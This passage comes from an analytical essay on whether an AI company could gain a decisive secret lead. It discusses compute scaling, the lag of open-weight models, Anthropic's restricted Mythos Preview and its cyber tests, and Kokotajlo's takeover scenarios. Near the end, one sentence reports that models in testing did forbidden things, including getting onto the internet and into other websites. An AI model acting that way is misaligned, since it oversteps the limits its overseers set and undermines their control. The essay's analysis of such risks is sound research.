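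The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models were about 61 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. In the equation, a 61-fold advantage raises a score of 50% to about 80%. Developer effects accounted for 14% to 34% of the differences in performance, depending on the group of models.

The best models reached the top mainly through scale, so this is less encouraging than it seems for anyone who hopes to get ahead with a secret. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30% to 85%, while training compute grew by a factor of about 5,000. In log odds, the score rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3, while GPT-4.5 was less efficient than expected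 for its developer and date, which subtracted 1.3. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

Methods mattered more for small models. Among large developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of about 15% fell 50-fold, with shared methods and developer effects contributing about equally. Including small developers, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

### How far to trust these figures

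Mertens and colleagues define the developer effect to include good data, skilled engineering and the use of larger models as teachers, so it is not a measure of secrets. A competitor could know all about a company's data and still be unable to buy it. Using a larger model as a teacher also makes a developer look more efficient than it is, because the calculation includes the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train the larger one.

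The study provides the least information about the companies with the most valuable secrets. It includes few models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and their developer effects are not statistically distinguishable from those of small developers. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, OpenAI could have been anywhere from one-fifth to several hundred times as efficient as the small developers.

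Compute efficiency also varied a lot within each company. Even after allowing for release dates, a developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got about 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. All of a company's teams can in principle use its secrets, so something else must cause much of this variation. Some of it may come from specialisation, since a model built for one purpose can do poorly on a general test.

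The 80–90% figure depends heavily on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The study's estimate, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, comes from a website that estimates the size of closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's later Grok 4, and calls that figure speculative. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the assumed compute, scale would account for about 2.1 of the 2.5 rise, not all of it. Compute also seems to help large models less. β₁ fell from 0.79 to 0.47 when the study included only the larger models of major developers. With this lower β₁ and a tenth of the assumed compute, scale would account for about half the rise.

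The study repeats its comparison without the models whose compute it took from that website, and this version has a different problem. The best recent model is then DeepSeek-V3, which activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes. The study appears to count all 671 billion, which gives about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is what one gets by counting only the active ones. On Epoch's figures DeepSeek-V3 used just four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With the study's β₁, that would contribute about 0.5 to the rise in log odds rather than 1.5, and less than the 0.7 from shared methods. (Correcting the data would also change β₁ somewhat.)

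So compute was probably the largest reason the very best models improved, but "80–90%" looks too precise and perhaps too high. That figure also comes mainly from one test. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, compute explained a bit less of the improvement at the frontier, about 73–75%, and shared methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 11 instead of 7.5.

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because their data do not include the compute that models use while reasoning. One of these was o1, the most important omission for the question of secrecy. When the researchers included the ten models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, just as other companies were starting to use the reasoning method. The study therefore provides little evidence about the period when one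 secret may have mattered most.

The study also cannot measure how long secrets last, because it estimates a single effect for each developer over the whole period. If only one company had a trick for six months, the trick's effect would be split between that company's average, the shared progress and the unexplained remainder.

### How far open-weight models trail

The usual way to estimate catch-up time is to measure how far the best open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

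In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The method favors open-weight models because it counts a near tie as catching up. If an open-weight model must score higher to count as caught up, the 2026 lag is six months.

Other measures give a range of lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on a different index, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had by June 2026 matched the score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model by then, scored 60, so a model can be only a few months behind an older rival and still be far behind the newest one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions a lag of about seven months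 on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

R1 appeared when open-weight models were unusually close to the best closed ones. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since. Impressions of how fast it is closing have been unreliable. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model starts a discussion about how the gap is smaller than ever.

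### Why the real gap may be different

Open-weight models may well be further behind than Epoch's estimate of four months. Developers can train for well-known public tests, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on those with private questions. Closed companies also don't always release their best models, and an index of released models leaves those out.

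High scores may not mean that a model is useful either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. If so, DeepSeek had matched o1's scores in four months but had not taken much of OpenAI's business. They think the open-weight models of mid-2026 are different, and say that GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose and published, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

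The choice of scale can make a gap between developers seem to disappear. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, because both get close to the maximum. The proof assumes that the developer with the fixed budget also benefits from better chips and methods. On many measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap never closes.

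If one model gets 99.9% of steps right and another gets 99%, their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than one percentage point. On a 100-step job where every step must be right, the first succeeds about 90% of the time and the second about 37%. Long and difficult jobs probably matter more for a decisive lead than exam questions do, so it is only weak reassurance when rivals' test scores catch up.

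These lags may also be overestimates. People who test open-weight models with private questions often run them through outside hosting companies, and faults in how those companies set up a model can lower its score. More importantly, the developers of open-weight models are not usually the leader's closest competitors. Epoch AI's data for February and early March 2026 include new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with scores of about 155, 157 and 158. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so by this measure the second-best group was barely behind the leader.

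### Who can use a leaked method

One of the six conditions for a decisive secret lead was that rivals can't use what leaks. Guo and colleagues name three things that matter for the method behind R1: difficult questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power for the reinforcement learning. They also needed a strong base model. DeepSeek had all of these by late 2024, so OpenAI's brief announcement of o1 was very useful to it. A university laboratory with a few dozen chips could have studied the same idea, but it would have lacked the computing power to match o1.

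After DeepSeek published, developers with little compute benefited, but mostly by making better small models. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several such models and released them. This fits the pattern in the 809 models, where better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a modest score, but using more compute did more to raise the highest score.

A developer willing to arrive later, though, does not need as much compute as the leader had. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, used about an eleventh of its training compute, and the two models' scores were within the margin of error. If shared methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would explain less than a twofold saving over that time. The rest could come from Moonshot's own methods, distillation, training for the tests, or an error in the estimate for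 GPT-5, which Epoch calls speculative. Whatever the explanation, having more chips did not keep OpenAI far ahead on this measure for long.

Compute therefore seems to help most with reaching a result first, and methods with matching it cheaply later. A team with a secret method and few chips is poorly placed to lead. If its method makes each chip as useful as ten of anyone else's, but a large company has a hundred times as many chips, the company is still ahead by a factor of ten. Even if both start with the same number of chips, the secret gives the team only a short lead. At the pace of 2012 to 2020, when the compute behind the largest models doubled about every six months, a rival could make up a tenfold disadvantage in about 20 months by using more compute, without learning the method. To keep its lead, the team would have to add chips as fast as its rival.

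A large company that has both a secret method and the most chips is better placed, because most of the world couldn't match it even if the method leaked. But its closest rivals have plenty of chips and strong models of their own, so they are best able to use a leak, and a decisive lead would have to be a lead over them too.

Yudkowsky expected a method far more valuable than any in these data, and the data don't rule one out. On AIME, o1's method raised OpenAI's score from 9% to 74%, a large, sudden improvement of the kind Hanson thought was rare. DeepSeek still matched it in 130 days, after OpenAI had shown that it was possible.

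## AI models withheld from the public in 2026

DeepSeek took 130 days to match o1, counting from o1's public release. For Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at finding software flaws, the count can start earlier, because Anthropic made a first version available to its own staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

This was an internal deployment, in which a company uses a model in its own work before or without a public release. Anthropic had introduced a new 24-hour review of the model's behavior before letting it act more widely inside the company, according to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Anthropic must have known something about what the model could do during training, so even 24 February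 is a little late as a starting point.

### How word got out

The public learned of Mythos 30 days later, on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post about the model was in a data store that anyone could search, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune alerted it, and blamed "human error" in the set-up of the system that publishes its website. The files also included details of a private event for chief executives (Nolan, 2026).

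Anthropic called the files early drafts of content it was considering for publication. So the leak revealed that the model existed and what Anthropic thought of it, which can be stated in a sentence, but apparently not the training method or the weights. The leak also happened because Anthropic was preparing to tell people about the model, and a team that never meant to announce its model would have had no draft blog post to leak.

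Anthropic said in April that many of its partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so other large companies knew about it for part of those 30 days.

### Who received access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The *System Card* (2026), published that day, describes it as the company's most capable model so far. Anthropic said that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to a selected group through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software before others had a comparable tool. The ability to find flaws also helps attackers, who need only one that the defenders have missed.

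*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists the twelve launch partners, which include Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access at launch to more than 40 organisations that it did not name. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so at first it was partly paying for others' use of the model. Its existing terms excluded any company controlled from China or Russia.

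The partners included Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors in AI, which would be an odd choice if Mythos were a secret weapon. Google's staff presumably never had the weights, but they could see for themselves what the model did, so they knew far more about the size of Anthropic's lead than an outsider reading the news.

### How soon another company matched it

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had access to Mythos Preview before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from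 Anthropic.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no defenders watching, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

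GPT-5.5 came out in April, so on this test a competitor caught up about two months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. The catch-up time may have been shorter, because OpenAI presumably used GPT-5.5 internally before releasing it. The leak was only a few weeks old by then, so OpenAI could hardly have built the model in response to it. Most likely, both companies were already working towards the same ability. If so, better security at Anthropic would have made no difference.

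Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models precisely. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and finished nine times in total, the split would be six to three or more uneven over a third of the time. Other tests show Mythos Preview ahead. Mosk cites one on turning known software flaws into working attacks, where it scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. In a different test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 120. So within two months OpenAI had come close to Mythos Preview but had not matched it on every test.

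### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

The developer of a competing closed model can make it refuse dangerous requests or limit who may make them, but nobody can do either reliably once a model's weights are public. AISI therefore also measured how long open-weight models take to reach the same level. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at four to seven months. That is similar to or slightly longer than the general lag of open-weight models, and shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for most of 2025.

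On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On the long simulations, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulations than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Sonnet 4.5 had not been the best model of its time, so DeepSeek V4-Pro probably lagged the best models by more than seven months on long tasks. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

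In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind the leader can reliably do tasks about 35% to 55% as long as the leader can.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. If the usual lag held, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when this will happen. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the most recent leading models on cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work the testers requested. The leading models in July were newer than April's Mythos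 Preview, so the gap between them and Kimi K3 does not show how close Kimi K3 was to Mythos Preview.

### What access gave those who had it

Mosk used Project Glasswing to measure the value of having a model that others lack. When a company finds and fixes a flaw in its software, it usually publishes a record of the flaw in a common international system. Mosk counted these records each month from October 2025 to September 2026 for 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM) and for 267 Chinese firms, which could never get the model. He then compared how much each group's count changed after the launch.

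Before the launch, a firm with access published about 29 flaws a month. Afterwards its count rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more flaws a month. The number of serious flaws rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. Flaws that had waited longer than three months did not become more common, so the firms were not simply releasing a backlog. The number of flaws credited to their own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

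Chinese firms make a natural comparison group because Anthropic had barred them before Mythos existed, but they are much smaller, publish under stricter government rules, and could use only Chinese AI models. Mosk found no sign that the rules had changed around the launch, and no difference between the groups when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier. His result shows the effect of Mythos Preview compared with weaker AI tools, not compared with no AI.

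He also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China. In that comparison the increase was only about 40%, and by one of his two tests it could plausibly be chance. The comparison ends in May, before Anthropic expanded the programme, and the effect in those first months was also smaller against the Chinese firms. Some of the 26 may also have had access without Anthropic naming them, which would make access look less useful than it was. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but "more than doubled" depends on using Chinese firms for comparison and on the longer period.

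Attackers do not seem to have gained from the extra disclosures. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Part of this fall is due to the firms publishing more flaws. If a firm publishes twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves without anyone being safer. In Mosk's comparison with the large firms outside China, the number exploited did not change. He could not observe how many flaws remained undiscovered or whether users installed the fixes.

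Unpublished flaws matter more for a decisive lead. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. So for a while, a small group knew about thousands of flaws in widely used software that nobody else knew about. These companies wanted to fix them, but a hostile team with the same model could have kept them secret, though it would still have had to get past well-defended systems, which AISI's tests did not include.

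Such an advantage also shrinks when others repair the software. Once Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, later owners of similar models cannot exploit it, so giving defenders a head start makes the capability less useful to the next team that acquires it.

### Results without the system

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that a model for mathematics had written, but it did not release the model. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

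Anthropic had let selected companies use its model, and most of what they found stayed private. OpenAI instead published a large sample of its model's results without giving outsiders access to the model. Competitors now know roughly which problems such a system can solve, which may persuade them to put more effort into mathematics. But the proofs reveal little about how OpenAI trained the model. Competitors could train on the manuscripts, though they can't send the model thousands of their own questions, as distillers do with models on sale.

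Mathematics suits this approach because readers can verify a proof without trusting its author. Readers cannot tell from the manuscripts how long OpenAI had the ability before it published, or how good its other unreleased models are. If another company has an equally good system and has kept it secret, OpenAI may have no lead in mathematics.

### Pressures to conceal and to reveal

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 what companies would do with models that could meaningfully help to build better AI. Of the 20 who addressed this clearly, ten expected secrecy, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer. The paper's summary says that 17 of the 25 made a broader prediction, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced coding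 and research systems for themselves. The paper doesn't explain how that figure fits with the ten who expected secrecy.

Competition was the most common reason for expecting secrecy and came up in 12 interviews. A company that sells a research tool also speeds up its competitors' research. Ten participants mentioned the shortage of computing power. Chips used to answer customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time, and one participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Six were concerned about security or rivals copying the model.

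On the other side, ten participants cited money as a reason companies might not keep a model secret. One, who had founded a start-up, thought people overrate the chances of secrecy because the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Seven thought governments might step in, and one of them expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a model to itself. Others mentioned that some companies have a culture of openness, or that customers know far more about their own fields than an AI company does and would pay well for the model.

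These counts show which reasons participants thought of, not how strong those reasons are. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before any of the events of 2026.

Those events suggest that companies have options between keeping a model internal and releasing it to the public. A company can sell a weaker version, as one participant predicted, or sell only to customers it chooses. In June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and said it did so because of the model's powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Releasing a model this way lets a company earn money from it without giving everyone access to all its capabilities.

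Investors and recruits are easier to satisfy in private than regulators are. SSI persuaded Nvidia to invest by showing it secret research, and a company can show recruits impressive work once they sign a confidentiality agreement. But private demonstrations increase the number of people who know about the work. Staff may also want public credit, and OpenAI's manuscripts let the company boast about its model without releasing it. Governments can learn of a model without the public finding out, as AISI did when it tested Mythos Preview. Participants in Field and colleagues' study generally used "internal models" to mean models withheld from the public, but not necessarily from governments.

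Revenue is probably the strongest of these pressures for companies that depend on it. It is also the one a team with a rich and patient backer could most easily resist.

### Knowing or not knowing how far ahead a rival is

A company that hides an AI model also changes how its rivals behave. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study such effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a mathematical model that grew out of work on races for advanced AI.

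Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a capability, *x*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state A beats state B is

e^(*mk*_A) / (e^(*mk*_A) + e^(*mk*_B))

The winner then uses the technology, and with probability 1 − *s* this causes a disaster that harms both. The number *m* measures how much a small advantage in performance helps. If A is ahead by 0.1, it wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 2 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 50. (Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race with a high *m* "decisive", but this concerns who wins the race, not how much power the winner gets.)

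If both states know each other's capability, how careful each one is depends on the gap between them. A state far ahead can be careful and still win, and one far behind gains little by rushing. Two states that are nearly level both cut safety to get in front. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by a number measuring how much the states dislike losing to each other. If that number is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader is ahead by only 0.09, the chance is 90%.

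If each state knows only its own capability, a weak state takes large risks because it assumes it is probably behind, while a strong state is more careful. Whether secrecy or openness is more dangerous overall depends on *m*. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, secrecy is more dangerous when *m* is below 6, and openness is when *m* is above 6. When *m* is 6, a state with an advantage of 0.1 has about a 65% chance of winning.

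Anthropic and OpenAI resemble two nearly level competitors who can see each other's scores, at least for the AI models that AISI has tested. The race model predicts that publishing those scores makes the companies less careful if they believe a small lead will decide everything, but more careful if they think luck matters more. In the race model, neither side can copy work, hire people or make discoveries during the race, so it can't predict how long a hidden lead would last.

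Secrecy can also make a rival try harder by leading it to imagine a lead that isn't there. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the United States Air Force expected hundreds of them by 1959. The Soviet Union hoped the Americans would give up the race, but they hurried to catch up. When the Americans discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

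A state that hides its strength may avoid such a response. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without testing any in public. The United States was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but no rival knew how far the programme had got, so none started a race. However, the two superpowers already had thousands of warheads, so a South African bomb did not threaten their lead. They had less reason to look closely than an AI company has when its nearest competitor goes quiet.

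## What changes if AI does the research

An AI company that keeps its research secret today still employs hundreds of people who can change jobs or talk to friends at other companies. If its own models did most of the research, it would need far fewer people. Each improved model would also speed up the research that leads to the next one. Forecasters who expect a decisive lead mostly have such a company in mind. It might keep its secrets longer and gain more from each one before it leaked.

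### AI workers as keepers of secrets

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that conflicts of interest among staff limit how far a human organisation can grow and make trade secrets hard to keep. The parts of an AI system need not have wishes of their own. With no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe, the system could pursue a secret plan for a long time.

A company can also treat AI workers in ways that would drive people to resign. It can record everything they write, erase their memories after each task and never let them leave. A handful of people might direct thousands of them, so fewer people might take secrets to a new employer. If only five people know a secret and a third of them change jobs each year, the first leaves after about seven months on average, compared with about one month for a group of 30.

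However, an AI workforce is vulnerable to theft because all the copies run on the same weights. Once a model can do AI research, a rival can gain the entire research staff, including the skill to build the model's successor, with a single theft.

Bostrom's argument also assumes that the AI workers are loyal. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta have all described models in testing that did things their makers had not foreseen or had forbidden. Some got onto the internet and into other people's websites. A company could hardly count on such models to keep its secrets, though none of this amounts to selling them to a competitor.

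### Kokotajlo's argument from faster research

In 2019 Christiano expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited this forecast of gradual, shared progress against the idea of a decisive lead. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast but still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

He first estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive in the industrial era. To make this more precise, he borrowed the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would rate about 400 points above the entire world in 1910. If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead shrinks from 30 years to between three years and about four months.

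He expected successful spying and leaking to become only slightly more common, because companies would still employ people and spies would still have to work their way into rival organisations. A secret that lasts a year today would still last about a year, but the leader would make 10 to 100 years of progress in that time. He also thought a project could survive without selling its best work, and pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

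Kokotajlo recalled that England tried to hoard its new technology during the Industrial Revolution, using laws to keep it in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thought an AI project would do better because one company leaks far less than a whole economy and would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

In the scenario he sketched, the leading companies "go quiet" and the best of them is a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales then cut its lead to six months, which he compared to 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. That range looks like a slip, because six months at 10 to 100 times the speed equals 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of 30 years, the lead would be decisive only if progress sped up at least 60-fold.

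Readers also questioned the analogies. One doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because nobody in 1910 produced enough fuel for its tanks. The same reader noted that the US invasion of Afghanistan ended in political defeat even though the opponents' weapons mostly dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

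Another reader objected that the 30-year figure applies to the largest countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to grow enormously before such a lead could help it. Kokotajlo, who said he had not looked up the numbers, answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, so his conquest owed as much to politics as to better weapons.

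### Christiano's objections

Christiano thought that a company which hoarded its inventions would run out of money. Ordinary companies license their inventions and spend the fees on inventing more. A company that refuses has less to spend on research than its competitors. In an economy growing 10 or 100 times faster than the industrial one, even a rich backer would soon have little money compared with the companies that sold things. If the inventions made the company far more productive than everyone else, it could come to dominate by selling its products, without secrecy.

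Christiano also thought AI progress depended mainly on computing power, energy, data and other software, while Kokotajlo gave more weight to a few very clever people talking to each other. If Christiano is right, a project would need a large share of the world's spending to outdo the rest of the world. Christiano said this would make it a "coalition of states" rather than a project.

Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project, whose budget would then grow as fast as the economy. Another reader suggested that a company could sell access to an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo liked this answer, and AI companies now work this way. Selling access weakens the objection about money, although competitors can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their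 own models on its answers.

Christiano readily agreed that a large country could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and he thought this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. So they disagreed mostly about companies.

### Kokotajlo's correction

A few months after publishing his argument, Kokotajlo realised that it contained a "big mistake". He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) (Kokotajlo, 2021). If a leader holds ideas that its rival would need three years to find, it is three years ahead. If everybody then starts finding ideas ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months to find those same ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hoard ten times as many ideas.

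He compared the projects to two cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if each project relies on its own discoveries. If 90% of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

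The wind stands for public research, which supplies 90% of the leader's new ideas in Kokotajlo's example. He concluded that in this case staying three years ahead throughout the transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. But he thought one corporation would probably gain a decisive lead if it did 30% of the research that mattered at the start of a transition lasting several years. He gave no calculation for the 30%. He explained that he had imagined the corporation taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", with the help of its technology, rather than fighting the United States.

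The correction applies to how soon rivals make discoveries on their own. It doesn't affect his claim about leaks, which may well continue at a human pace while research speeds up. But if rivals also have fast AI researchers, they will rediscover the leader's methods sooner, and no security can prevent that.

### Four months at ten times the pace

When the leader's research speeds up, the same delay leaves a rival further behind. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader does with a four-month delay, which is about how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. At today's pace, the rival is four months of progress behind. If the leader's research runs three times as fast and the delay stays the same, the rival is 12 months of today's progress behind. At ten times the pace, it is 40 months behind.

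If the delay shrinks in proportion, the gap stays at four months of progress at the old pace, however fast research becomes. The delay will probably shrink by less than that, because AI can speed up only some parts of it. For example, the rival might take one month to hear about a result, which depends on people, and another three months to reproduce it, which AI can speed up.

| Pace of research | Gap if the delay stays at four months | Gap if only the work of copying speeds up | Gap if the whole delay shrinks in proportion |
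|---|---|---|---|
| today's | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 13 months | 4 months |

(All the gaps are in months of progress at today's pace.)

Copying will speed up only if the rival has also automated its research, and it may have done so later than the leader. Suppose the pace of research at both companies doubles every six months, and the rival follows the same path four months behind. When the leader reaches 10 times today's pace, the rival will be working at about 6 times. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the rival will then be behind by about 32 months of progress at today's pace, although it will still need only four months to reach the position the leader holds at that time.

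A rival with fewer chips takes longer to copy the leader. If the leader can train a new model in one month, a rival with a quarter of the computing power needs four. The extra three months lengthen a four-month lag to seven months. If progress is ten times as fast, the gap grows from 40 to 70 months of progress at the original pace.

Stealing the weights closes the gap at once, provided the thief has the chips to run the model. The gap reopens sooner if the thief has fewer chips than the leader. If research speed is proportional to computing power, which is a crude assumption, a thief with a quarter of the leader's chips works at 2.5 times today's pace while the leader works at 10 times. After four months, the leader is again ahead by 30 months of progress at today's pace, unless the thief steals another model.

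No one knows how large a gap would be decisive. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, illustrates how much AI can change in two years. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) In late 2023 Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot that couldn't process photographs, and by late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours. A gap of 40 months is well over two years. But a leader whose rival copies everything after four months would have to work at 90 times today's pace to be 30 years ahead.

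Comparing such figures is risky because Kokotajlo's 30 years included ships, guns and factories, which faster AI research doesn't automatically produce. A company whose AI was 40 months ahead might have weapons no better than anyone else's. Aschenbrenner would answer that sufficiently advanced AI could soon design better ones, and that a lead of one to three years would then be decisive.

### What METR found at Anthropic

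In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would speed up by only about 35%. For a larger gain, AI would also have to help with the other 74%.

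Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to check.

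Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia* reports the main result of 11 weeks' work by four METR researchers. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3. The scores came from every model Anthropic had built, and Rodriguez notes that three were unreleased and better than any model the public had seen.

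METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports this figure. That implies Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Researchers still mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, some thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which shows that a person's impression can differ greatly from the progress of a whole company.

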